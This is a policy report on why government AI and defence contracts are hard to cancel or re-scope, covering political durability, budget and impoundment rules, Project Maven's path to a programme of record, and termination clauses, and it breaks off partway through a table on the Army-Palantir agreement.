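# Procurement lock-in and the political durability of government AI contracts

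## What makes a government contract hard to cancel

Procurement lock-in occurs when leaving or changing a government contract takes so much money, time or political support that governments rarely do it, even when they have good reason. It is an old problem in defence, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because AI contracts have grown larger. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their AI models, and the Army said it planned to buy up to $10 billion of software from the data-analytics firm Palantir (Toh and Gledhill, 2025, *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*).

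When someone finds a serious risk in an AI system that an agency is already using, an official has to decide whether the government can stop using it. If it can't, the official may want to re-scope the contract, which means changing its permitted uses, size or sites without ending it. Two separate obstacles can make either step difficult.

### Switching cost and political durability

Switching cost is the money, time and capability lost in replacing one supplier's system with another's. In *Procurement, Capacity and Soverignity*, the public-administration scholar Donald Moynihan traces it to three causes in digital services: contracts that are expensive to break, the government's lost ability to do the work itself, and layers of technology so interdependent that replacing one disrupts the rest. His plainest example is spaceflight. The US government increasingly has to rely on Elon Musk's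 SpaceX to send astronauts into orbit. That would be true even if no member of Congress cared about the firm, because there are hardly any other suppliers.

A programme is politically durable when enough influential people want to keep it that it can survive attempts to cancel or shrink it. One example is the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft built by Boeing. The Air Force ordered two prototypes in 2024, out of a planned fleet of 26, but the Pentagon later decided to cancel the programme. No American unit flew the E-7, so cancelling would have taken nothing out of service. Congress still refused, and required the Pentagon to spend $1.1 billion on finishing the prototypes, according to *Pentagon Relents, Seeks Funds for E-7 Wedgetail* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

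A government contract can be hard to cancel because the product is difficult to replace or because members of Congress oppose ending it, and either obstacle can exist without the other. When the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the administration cancelled a $200 million contract without asking Congress, but the technical work of replacing the model remained. Good engineering and contract terms can make a product easier to replace, but they don't reduce opposition from a committee chairman who wants the programme to continue.

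### The path the money takes

In the United States a defence programme gets its money in stages, and different people can stop it at each one.

| Stage | Who decides | How a programme can stop here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The agency, the defence secretary and the White House budget office | They leave it out of the President's yearly budget request, or ask only for the cost of closing it |
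| Authorisation | The armed services committees, then both chambers of Congress | They withhold approval or forbid a particular use of funds |
| Appropriation | The appropriations committees, then both chambers | They provide no money for it |
| Contract award | The agency's contracting officials | They do not sign, do not order more, or end the contract early |
| Subcontracts | The prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract | It drops one of the firms it pays to do part of the work, and the programme carries on |

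The yearly defence authorisation act sets policy and restrictions but does not itself provide money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act explains. Outsiders can use it as a forecast, since it has historically been a fairly good guide to what Congress will fund. The money comes from the appropriations act, which can differ from the Pentagon's request. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the Pentagon $839.2 billion, $8.4 billion more than it had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026).

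Delay also tends to favour existing programmes. When Congress has not passed its annual appropriations by 1 October, the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a stopgap that lets agencies keep spending at a set rate, such as the previous year's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations. A programme funded last year can then keep running while its critics wait for a vote.

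The E-7 moved back and forth between cancellation and survival for more than a year. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force asked for about $200 million to shut the programme down. Congress appropriated more than five times that amount, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink Suggests E-7 Program Remains Unresolved* reports. The authorisation bill, as printed by TWZ (2025), also barred the Pentagon from using the year's funds to terminate the prototype contract or wind down the production line. In February 2026 Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, promised to spend the money and deliver the plan for future production that Congress had demanded, but said that delivering a plan "does not mean we're going to put it in the budget." The 2027 request contained no money to buy the aircraft.

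The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then reversed course, telling the House Appropriations Committee in May that he had asked the White House budget office to restore the E-7. The formal amendment followed on 17 June. The White House proposed to pay for it by taking money from a Navy radar-plane account and a classified Air Force line (Scanlon, 2026, *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye*). The House accepted the Air Force transfer but blocked the Navy one (Novelly, 2026, *House, mostly, backs $1.5B White House moves to fund E-7 Wedgetail*), so even a proposal to restore one programme met opposition from the defenders of another.

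Local interest was probably not the only reason for the reversal. Hegseth was answering Tom Cole, whose Oklahoma district includes the base that houses most of the E-3 aircraft the E-7 would replace. But a missile had destroyed one of those E-3s on the ground in Saudi Arabia in March, an Australian E-7 had helped the United Arab Emirates detect Iranian missiles and drones, and the satellites that were supposed to make the aircraft unnecessary could not yet do the job. Six former Air Force chiefs of staff had also argued for keeping the E-7. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the reason for the reversal unclear, but the magazine is not neutral, since the association that publishes it campaigned for the aircraft.

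### Can the executive just not spend the money?

Mostly no. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 starts from the premise that the President must commit the funds Congress has appropriated. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, sets out the two ways to hold money back:

- A deferral is a temporary delay. The law allows it for contingencies, for savings that come from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another statute specifically provides for it. It cannot run past the end of the fiscal year.
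- A rescission is a proposal to cancel the money for good, and here policy disagreement is an acceptable reason. The President may withhold the funds for 45 days of continuous congressional session. If Congress has not passed a bill agreeing by then, the agency must make the money available again.

Under the Impoundment Control Act, the executive branch cannot defer a programme's funding because it dislikes the programme. According to *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), a guide by the Washington watchdog group CREW, the Pentagon made an unauthorised policy deferral when it kept withholding money for the V-22 aircraft after Congress had declined to cancel the funding. Rescissions, which cancel funding permanently, seldom succeed either. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) notes that the rescission that became law in July 2025 was the first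 a president had won under the Act since 1992.

The exception in practice, if not in law, is the "pocket rescission", in which the President proposes a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. The Trump administration cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid this way in 2025, and on 25 September 2026 announced the same for roughly $810 million more, as The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026) recounts. GAO considers the tactic illegal because it would let a president in effect rewrite the law by shortening how long funds last. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation stand in an emergency order, over Justice Kagan's dissent, but did not decide whether the tactic is lawful. Both rounds cut programmes such as foreign aid, immigration services and health research, not weapons.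 For a defence contract, the tactic is a possible but contested way out, and it works only when the money is about to expire.

All of these rules protect an appropriation, not a particular contract. If Congress funds headsets for soldiers, the Army can drop the firm that makes them and hire another without withholding any of the money. Something close to this happened with the Army's augmented-reality headsets. The Army hired Microsoft to develop prototypes in 2018 and signed a production agreement with the firm worth up to $22 billion in 2021. In 2022 an inspector general found that officials had still not defined what level of user acceptance would count as success. By 2025, Toh and Gledhill report, the Army had spent $1.5 billion without choosing a prototype that worked, and was handing the contract to another firm, Anduril, rather than ending the programme.

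The case also illustrates why a high contract ceiling is weak evidence that a contract will be hard to leave. The $22 billion ceiling was the most the Army could spend under the production agreement. By 2025, the whole effort since 2018 had cost about 7% as much.

### Spinney's hypothesis

Legislators sometimes insist on a programme that the Pentagon itself wants to end. *Defense Power Games*, an essay published in October 1990 by the Pentagon analyst Franklin Spinney, offers one explanation based on two practices. Front loading means starting a programme with small sums while understating what it will cost later. Political engineering means spreading contracts over many legislators' districts, so that legislators would lose votes by cancelling the programme. In Spinney's account, front loading gets the programme funded, and political engineering keeps it funded once the true cost comes out.

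Front loading works because the Pentagon plans five years ahead while Congress appropriates one year at a time. Spinney argued that planners in the 1970s and 1980s routinely assumed that budgets would grow faster than they recently had, that new equipment would take a rising share, and that each weapon would get cheaper as production sped up. These assumptions made room in the first year for far more programmes than later budgets could pay for. The plan for 1983 to 1987 projected a budget of $401 billion in its last year, but Congress provided $286 billion. The shortfall over the five years was $305 billion.

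Despite a gap of that size, by Spinney's count the Pentagon cancelled only one major programme in those years, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, and it did so because the gun performed badly. It usually responded to the gap by buying fewer of everything, more slowly, at a higher price each. In April 1990 it cut its planned purchase of B-2 stealth bombers from 132 to 75. This 43% cut in aircraft saved only 19% of the total cost and raised the price of each bomber by 43%, to $815 million. The same problem applies to reducing the scope of an AI contract instead of ending it. Where the government has already paid for most of the development, a smaller order saves much less than its size suggests.

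Spinney thought that complex weapons suit both practices. Nobody knows early on what such a weapon will cost, so an optimistic estimate is hard to refute. A complex weapon also has more subsystems and needs more subcontracts, each of which is a chance to place work in a politically important district. His main example was the B-2. When some members of Congress began organising to cancel it in July 1989, its prime contractor, Northrop, released figures showing jobs and profits at stake in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts.

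Spinney's account is an insider's polemic, written to push Congress into reform, and it claims more than its evidence supports. Work was spread across 383 districts, but that is not evidence that anyone voted differently because of it, and a $60 billion programme will have suppliers nearly everywhere whether or not anyone planned it. As evidence of intent, Spinney relies heavily on a 1982 remark by John Lehman, then Navy secretary, that it was "too late" to stop the expansion to 600 ships because the budget was already front-loaded. Spinney concedes that Lehman turned out to be wrong, since Congress had other constituents to satisfy and cut the growth. In the summer of 1990 the House even refused to pay for more B-2s.

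A page on Defense and the National Interest, the website that hosts *Defense Power Games*, offers a reading that does not require a plot. On this reading, defence firms compete on political skill because they have one customer and face little ordinary market pressure, and no contractor can neglect that skill. With or without a plot, the argument leads to predictions, which the following sections test against statistical studies of how legislators vote and against the programmes that Congress and the Pentagon did manage to cancel.

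### Three kinds of AI purchase

Whether any of this carries over to AI depends on what the government has bought.

Access to models means paying to use an AI model that a company has trained. The $800 million in contracts with four firms falls into this category. Software platforms are the systems where an agency keeps its data and its staff work. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse satellite images and drone footage. A platform can run another company's model, and an agency may or may not be able to remove that model and keep the platform. Computing infrastructure means data centres, chips, the power to run them, and the cloud services that firms sell on top of them. Moynihan mentions Oracle, whose cloud and data-management systems much of the US government and military relies on.

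As a first guess, contracts for model access have little political protection, and their switching cost depends on how many other systems rely on the model. Platforms should have the highest switching costs. Infrastructure is the most likely to gain the kind of support Spinney described, because a data centre is in a particular legislator's district. Front loading could occur in all three, since the cost of AI is at least as uncertain as that of a bomber. Toh and Gledhill point out that the military is buying a growing number of AI capabilities without competition, so there may be no second supplier ready when the first has to be replaced.

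### What to ask about a contract

Someone who has to judge how hard a particular contract will be to change can work through these questions in order.

1. Is this still a trial, or has it become a permanent programme with its own place in the budget?
2. What does the contract itself charge for leaving?
3. How long would it take to replace the system, and what would the agency do without in the meantime?
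4. Where do the money and the jobs go, subcontractors included?
5. How much does local money of that kind change the way legislators vote?
6. Why did some weapons programmes survive attempts to end them, and does this one share those features?
7. How did governments cancel others that were just as large and as widely spread?
8. If the purchase is a data centre or something like it, does it gather the same kind of support as a weapons plant?
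9. Which terms would let the government cut the contract back, and who would have to use them?

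## Telling when a trial has become a permanent programme

Agencies can and do end AI trials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 federal AI purchases, three of which agencies had retired by February 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, retired the other two, one of them after choosing to keep the supplier for another year. GAO did not pick a representative sample, so these cases don't show how often agencies cancel AI purchases.

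An agency finds it harder to leave a contract as the purchase grows, and the contract's name is often a poor guide to how far it has grown. The first three of the four steps below are rough stages that can overlap. Only the fourth, a programme of record, is an official category, meaning a programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan.

| Step | Budget | Staff and users | Document that shows it | What leaving takes |
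| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial | Small or short-term money, often for research | A project team and a few users, who still have their old tools | A research or prototype agreement, or an order for evaluation licences | The agency lets the contract run out |
| Wider licence | A contract for several years, which the agency draws on through separate orders | Hundreds or thousands of users, with help from the supplier's engineers | A production contract, or a written justification for buying without competition | The agency has to find a substitute for a tool people use |
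| Enterprise use | A raised ceiling, or one agreement that covers many offices | Whole commands or departments, which stop using older systems | An enterprise agreement, or an announcement that opens the system to a whole service | The agency has to bring back or rebuild what the system replaced |
| Programme of record | Its own budget line and planned money for five years | A programme office, a director and formal training | A directive from senior officials, then the yearly budget documents | Officials have to take out planned money, and Congress can put it back |

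The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 belong near the bottom of this scale despite their high spending ceilings, because they were for development. They also fell outside the normal procurement rules. GAO has warned that agreements of this type risk reducing transparency, so there may be fewer documents to check.

Some AI enters government without a trial. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's common buying, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. An inventory of an agency's AI therefore has to cover ordinary software renewals too.

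The word "evaluation" can also mislead. HigherGov, a website that publishes federal contract data, lists an order for Palantir "evaluation licenses" for the financial operations of the Defense Information Systems Agency. The agency placed the order without competition, under the Army's existing agreement with Palantir. The order is still for a trial, but it covers one firm's product, and expanding it would need little new paperwork.

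### Project Maven climbs the scale

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to detect and track objects in surveillance footage. Google, its main industry partner, withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over the contract (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). At the trial stage, a government can often change suppliers without ending the programme.

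Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible, and that they then could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries. Without such requirements, it is hard to show that a trial has failed. The same officials said they had given several AI firms fairly small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases, which is a careful way to run a trial.

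In September 2020 Palantir won a competition for a research contract worth up to $91.2 million. The firm used the contract to adapt its commercial platform into the Maven Smart System, which merges many military data feeds into one display and helps staff find and choose targets. The contract could not run past the end of 2022.

What happened next matters most for anyone judging exit. In April 2023 the Army wanted five months of licences and wrote a justification for buying them without competition, Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023). Contracting staff gave these reasons:

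- Only Palantir's product met all the government's requirements, and building another system like it would take several years.
- Competing systems would need dozens or even hundreds of extra data connections.
- Palantir held over 800 patents on aspects of the platform, and only its own staff had the knowledge to support it.
- The government owned no rights to the code that Palantir had developed under the research contract.

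Officials write such documents to defend a purchase they already want to make, so they have a reason to make the alternatives look slow. But the government's lack of rights in the code is a contractual fact. The Maven Smart System was already technically difficult to replace by 2023, before it gained most of its funding and users. At that time it had at most hundreds of licences and no budget line of its own.

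The wider licence followed in May 2024, when the Pentagon signed a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The first order, for $153 million, expanded the licences from a base of hundreds (Defense Daily, *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon planned to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or for one function such as transport (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). A year later it added $795 million, also for licences, raising the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029 (Defense Daily, *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System*, 2025).

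By March 2026 every combatant command was using the Maven Smart System (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the growth to the war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

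The systems an agency has stopped running are probably a better sign of enterprise use than the number of users. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Staff can go back to the old systems while they still run, but once the military has shut them down and the people who knew them have moved on, leaving Maven means buying or rebuilding several systems at once.

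### What the 2026 directive changed

On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. Maven's supporters wanted stable funding, and the change would give it its own budget line and a place in the five-year plan, as DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) explains.

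In his memo of almost two dozen instructions, Feinberg ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to take over running the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and ordered all Maven Smart System contracts moved to the Army's enterprise agreement with Palantir (DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026)). The office's staff page now lists a Maven Smart System programme director (CDAO). An office that runs only one system adds few staff, but it creates a group of officials whose work depends on keeping the system.

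Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the military services don't organise training and maintenance for a system until it becomes a programme of record. The directive therefore affects much more than the budget, because formal training produces thousands of people who know one product and not its rivals.

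The money changed sharply. The budget line that pays for Maven, called Mission Command Applications, had about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. The Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for 2027, of which more than $1.5 billion was for wider access to Maven, and plans to ask for over $1.9 billion in each of the four following years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The Maven request for that single year is larger than the ceiling meant to last until 2029. (A figure of $2.3 billion also circulates. It covers Maven and a second system, the Joint Fires Network, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* sets out.)

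The budget line is a safer guide than the name to whether a trial has become permanent, because related programmes can have similar names. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split Project Maven, and the part that went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency became a programme of record, simply called Maven, in 2023. Palantir's Maven Smart System got the same status only through the 2026 directive. Someone who read in 2023 that "Maven" was a programme of record could have thought Palantir's platform had that status three years before it did.

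Opinions differ on how much the new status matters. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was as permanent a position as a programme can get in the department. A former senior defence official worried instead that Palantir might make Maven the single platform for commanding forces, which "would lock them in for a decade." Probasco thought the status unnecessary and doubted that Maven would have grown so fast if it had received the status earlier, because the programme had succeeded with very little structure.

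The change may also help oversight. Feinberg justified it partly by promising rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, and Congress can find, question and cut a separate budget line more easily than money spread across other accounts. Burger is right that the status makes a programme harder to end quietly, but it doesn't make ending it impossible. The 2027 request gives a legislator with doubts about Maven a much clearer target than anything the Pentagon published in 2023.

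### The platform outlasts the models

Although the Pentagon paid for the development of the Maven Smart System, Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins object to this arrangement, as does Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, which points out that Congress's annual defence policy bill appears to resist a subscription model for missile defence but not for surveillance and targeting.

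According to the 2023 justification, the government owns the data it puts into the system and has broad rights to use its own training data, models and code after Palantir has modified them. In principle it could take those to another supplier, but it could not take the platform that connects them.

Palantir's Maven platform is built to accept other firms' products. When the company won the 2024 contract, its head of defence growth told reporters that it wanted to be able to add any new sensor or AI tool the government bought (Albon). The platform later included language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The administration blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, and the Pentagon has struggled to remove the firm's Claude model from important systems, but Maven's user numbers doubled that year.

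The government can change models without giving up the platform, which is one advantage of this arrangement. A dispute over a model is therefore weak evidence of whether the platform can be removed. Each new tool that Palantir connects gives users another reason to keep the platform. Someone assessing a purchase like this should place the platform and each model on the scale separately, because Maven is at the top while a model inside it may still be at the first or second step.

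### A supplier with no product

The clearest recent case of a purchase that fits none of the steps comes from "Funding Palantir", a one-page memo that Feinberg issued on 4 August 2026. He told the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through 31 March 2027, and to work with the military services on funding options from then until the end of 2028, "as needed." He credited the firm with helping the Pentagon understand delays in making and maintaining munitions, but did not name any product or the accounts that would pay. BOND, a programme that places business executives inside the Pentagon's procurement process, informed the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo*).

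Critics objected that the Pentagon named Palantir as the supplier first, when a department normally writes down what it needs and then companies compete (The Next Web, *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*). Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, noted that the memo does not mention the justifications the law requires for buying without competition.

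A Pentagon official replied that the memo was standard practice and that the department issues similar funding and planning memos for many suppliers, but declined to name another.

The department has a point about procedure, since a memo isn't a contract and the justification belongs to the order that follows it, as it did in 2023. Its absence from the memo does not prove that anyone broke a rule. The more important question is whether justifications appear when officials place the orders. The department's claim that such memos are routine is much weaker, because it could have supported the claim with a single comparable memo for another firm and did not.

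Feinberg's memo has the planning horizon of an established programme but the paperwork of a much smaller one. Like Maven's first contracts, it doesn't specify what Palantir must deliver, so an official who inherits the spending in 2028 will find it hard to show that it isn't working.

### Does front loading describe AI purchases?

Maven started small, as Spinney's front loading requires. Within seven years, its $91.2 million research contract had led to a one-year funding request of more than $1.5 billion.

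It is less clear that anyone understated Maven's later cost. The B-2's price per aircraft rose as the order shrank, but Maven's costs rose as its use grew from hundreds of licences to more than 100,000 people, and paying more for a larger service is not front loading. The Pentagon explained the higher 2025 ceiling as preparation for future demand.

Spending per user gives a rough check. The 2026 budget line, divided among the 50,000 to 100,000 people who used Maven that year, was $2,400 to $4,800 each. At the same rate, the 2027 request would cover roughly 400,000 to 800,000 users. The Pentagon may expect that many, the price per user may be rising, or the line may now include costs previously charged to other accounts. The last seems likely for at least part of the increase, given how much the directive consolidated. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart yet, because the Pentagon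 declined to tell DefenseScoop more about the initiative behind the request and much of Palantir's pricing is reportedly classified. The plan for 2028 to 2031 will provide a better test. If actual requests climb far above $1.9 billion a year without a matching rise in users, Spinney's description will fit.

Buyers can also understate costs unintentionally. Officials on Project Linchpin, an Army effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing infrastructure that supports it for years afterwards. In other cases, the full price is clear from the start. Firms offered the Army targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year in licence fees alone. The Army rejected the proposal and began looking for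 cheaper terms.

The purest test is a set of chatbot deals. In August 2025 GSA reported agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for use across the government at about $1 or less per agency. This is an extreme case of a small start, but $1 is obviously not the true cost, so the deals left the later price open instead of understating it the way a bomber's early budget did. They resemble an introductory offer, which a supplier can afford if enough customers stay after the price rises.

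The renewal price therefore matters most. By the time an agency negotiates it, staff may have built the chatbot into their daily work. The agency's bargaining position depends on whether they have also been using a rival chatbot.

Very low prices may instead let agencies try several products before they commit to one. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid tying themselves to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two early search engines that lost out to Google. GSA also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several firms' models. GSA tests the models before awarding multi-year contracts, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. It chose to pay by usage instead of buying licences because it expects most employees to use the tools only lightly. When the administration blacklisted Anthropic six months after the cheap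 deals, an agency that had been trying more than one product could still use another.

This reading is convincing where agencies run products side by side, because a cheap trial of three chatbots gives them information and alternatives to switch to. It is much less convincing where an agency takes the first $1 offer and makes it the default for everyone. That agency has moved from trial to enterprise use without spending enough to prompt a review of the decision, so the low price has removed one of the usual warnings. An agency in that position should get the renewal price in writing before it opens the tool to all its staff, and keep a second product in regular use until then.

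## Working out what the contract itself charges for leaving

Working out the legal price of leaving a US federal contract requires four facts: how much money the agency has committed so far, when the current period ends, which clause lets the agency stop early, and whether the supplier has built anything that only this customer can use. None of these can be learned from the headline value. The form of the contract mostly determines what the government owes and who bears the loss.

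| How the government stops | What it usually owes | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ends a fixed-price contract for convenience | The cost of work done, some profit on that work, and the cost of winding up | The government for work done; the supplier for the profit it expected on the rest |
| It ends the contract for default | The price of work it has accepted | The supplier, unless a court finds the default unjustified |
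| It lets an option lapse | Nothing for the later years | The supplier |
| It stops ordering under a contract with a guaranteed minimum | Any unmet part of the minimum, plus what it owes on open orders | Mostly the supplier |
| It declines to fund the next year of a multi-year purchase | A cancellation charge that the parties set in advance | The government, for the supplier's unrecovered start-up costs |
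| It ends an "other transaction" agreement | Whatever the parties negotiated | Depends on the agreement |
| It leaves a long lease or reserved computing capacity | Up to all the remaining payments | Mostly the government |

### Ending a contract without blaming anyone

Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract even if the supplier is not at fault, as long as it pays the supplier's costs so far. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, has a standard clause for fixed-price work, *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012). It requires only that a contracting officer determine that ending the contract is in the government's interest. The officer doesn't have to show that the system failed, so a newly discovered risk is reason enough.

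Once the notice arrives, the supplier must stop work, place no new subcontracts for it and end the existing ones. It normally has a year to submit its claim. If the two sides can't agree on a sum, the contracting officer sets it from these parts:

- the contract price of finished goods or services that the government has accepted but not yet paid for;
- the cost of the cancelled work so far, including start-up costs and the settlements the supplier owes its subcontractors;
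- a fair profit on the supplier's own costs, but none on work it never did;
- the reasonable cost of settling, such as lawyers, accountants and storage.

Leaving aside the cost of settling, the total can't exceed the contract price, minus earlier payments and the price of any work that continues.

Suppose a firm has a $100 million fixed-price contract to build an AI system, and has spent $40 million without delivering anything or being paid. If the government ends the contract, it owes the $40 million, a 10% profit on that sum and $2 million in settlement costs, or $46 million in all. If the whole job would have cost the firm $125 million, however, the clause allows no profit and reduces the payment for costs in proportion to the expected loss. The contract price covers 80% of the full cost, so the $40 million becomes $32 million and the government owes $34 million, including settlement costs.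 An agency that suspects its supplier was losing money should check before it settles.

The clause also lets the contracting officer cancel part of a contract, such as one site or one use. The supplier then has 90 days to ask for a higher price on what remains, so a contract cut in half may cost well over half the original price.

When the government cancels a contract, it gets the unfinished work, but it gets only the plans and information that the supplier would have had to hand over on completion. An agency that never bought rights to a platform's code doesn't gain them by cancelling.

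Many AI purchases use a shorter clause written for commercial products. It requires the government to pay a share of the price equal to the share of the work done, plus reasonable charges caused by the termination. For a software subscription, most of the exit cost therefore depends on whether the agency paid for the year in advance. Under cost-reimbursement contracts, which agencies use when they can't define the work well enough to fix a price, the government pays the supplier's costs whether or not the work is finished.

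An April 2025 executive order began an overhaul of the FAR, and agencies are adopting the new text before formal rule-making, according to GAO. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 49 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) keeps sections on profit, adjustment for loss and settlement by determination, so the basic method for calculating a termination settlement appears to survive. For an existing contract, the relevant clause is the one printed in that contract.

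### The A-12, and what it costs to blame the supplier

The government can terminate a contract for default when the supplier fails to deliver or falls so far behind that it clearly won't. It then pays only for work it has accepted. It can also charge the supplier the extra cost of buying the same thing elsewhere and demand back any advance payments for work it hasn't accepted. The supplier is excused if the failure had causes beyond its control. If a court later finds the termination unjustified, the standard clause treats it as a termination for convenience, and the government owes the supplier a settlement.

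Terminating a contract for default looks like the cheaper way to leave it, and the Navy did this with the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for its carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics had agreed in 1988 to develop the aircraft at a fixed price with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. By 1990 they were late and over cost, and they asked the Navy to change the terms. The Navy terminated the contract on 7 January 1991. It had paid the firms about $2.7 billion and demanded roughly half of that back for work it had never accepted, and the firms sued.

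The first trial judge sided with the firms, concluding that the Navy had ended the contract because the defence secretary's office had withdrawn its support, without properly judging the firms' performance. He converted the default into a termination for convenience and in 1998 awarded the firms about $1.2 billion. An appeals court reversed him the next year, and trial rulings in 2001 and 2007 upheld the default.

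The firms also argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The government answered that the facts were state secrets. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) the Supreme Court decided unanimously that, since judges couldn't examine the firms' defence, neither side could collect, so the firms kept the money they had received and got no more. The case settled in January 2014. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, gave the Navy three aircraft, and General Dynamics gave it a credit towards a destroyer, together worth about $400 million.

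So the Navy recovered about 30% of the $1.35 billion it had demanded, 23 years later and before adjusting for inflation. The Navy didn't necessarily choose badly, because the alternative could have meant paying the firms a further sum, and the 1998 award suggests how much. But choosing default led to two decades of litigation, and for much of that time nobody knew whether the firms owed the government a billion dollars or the government owed the firms that much.

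The A-12 programme stopped in January 1991. The legal ground for termination affected who would pay, and when, but didn't delay the end of the work. An official who needs to switch off an AI system quickly can therefore use termination for convenience and accept a bill that is fairly easy to estimate.

Termination for default also requires that the supplier missed a written requirement. The government therefore has no grounds for default when a system meets its specification but turns out to be dangerous, or when the requirements are as vague as those in Maven's first contracts. The judge in the A-12 case looked at the real reason for the decision, so an agency that ends a contract over a policy concern and calls it poor performance risks a similar lawsuit.

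### Contracts that simply run out

Many federal contracts have a short base period followed by options, which are further periods that the government can choose to buy. If it doesn't, the contract ends and the government owes nothing for the later years. The supplier then loses whatever it spent in the hope of renewal, so it may charge more in the early years. An Army enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion, which one general called the basis for coordinating defences against drones, has a five-year base and a five-year optional ordering period, according to the U.S. Army. The Army can leave most cheaply when that option comes up.

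An option also means that the contract expires at the end of its current period unless an official is willing to sign for more, whereas termination for convenience requires an official willing to stop work already under way.

Other contracts set no fixed quantity. Under an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, the agency agrees on terms and a ceiling, promises to buy a small guaranteed minimum, and places orders as it needs them. Once it has bought the minimum, it can stop ordering and owe only what the open orders require. A blanket purchase agreement sets prices and terms for future purchases, but GAO classes it as an agreement, not a contract, so only the orders commit money.

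### The Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir

On 31 July 2025 the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir for up to ten years and up to $10 billion. The agreement merged 75 contracts, 15 held by Palantir directly and 60 related ones, and lets other defence agencies buy through it. The U.S. Army (2025) described the $10 billion as the maximum potential value, not a commitment. According to the Pentagon's contract notice, which appears in HigherGov's *Indefinite Delivery Contract W519TC25D0039*, the contract has fixed prices, the Army received one bid, and each order is funded separately.

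The first step is to find the guaranteed minimum. "Once you meet that, you don't ever have to use that contract again," Danielle Moyer, the Army contracting official responsible, said in DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*. She declined to disclose the amount, according to Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025). It is probably no more than $13.8 million, because an agency normally has to set aside money for the minimum when it signs, and HigherGov's record, last updated three weeks after the signing, lists that much as committed.

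In *Consolidated Enterprise Agreement for Palantir USG Inc's Commercial Solutions*, Federal Compass, a commercial tracker of federal awards, lists 20 orders and a total of $414.1 million committed up to 30 December 2025. What follows assumes that the Army stopped everything that day.

| Part of the agreement | Amount | What the Army would have owed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | $10 billion | Nothing on the unused $9.6 billion |
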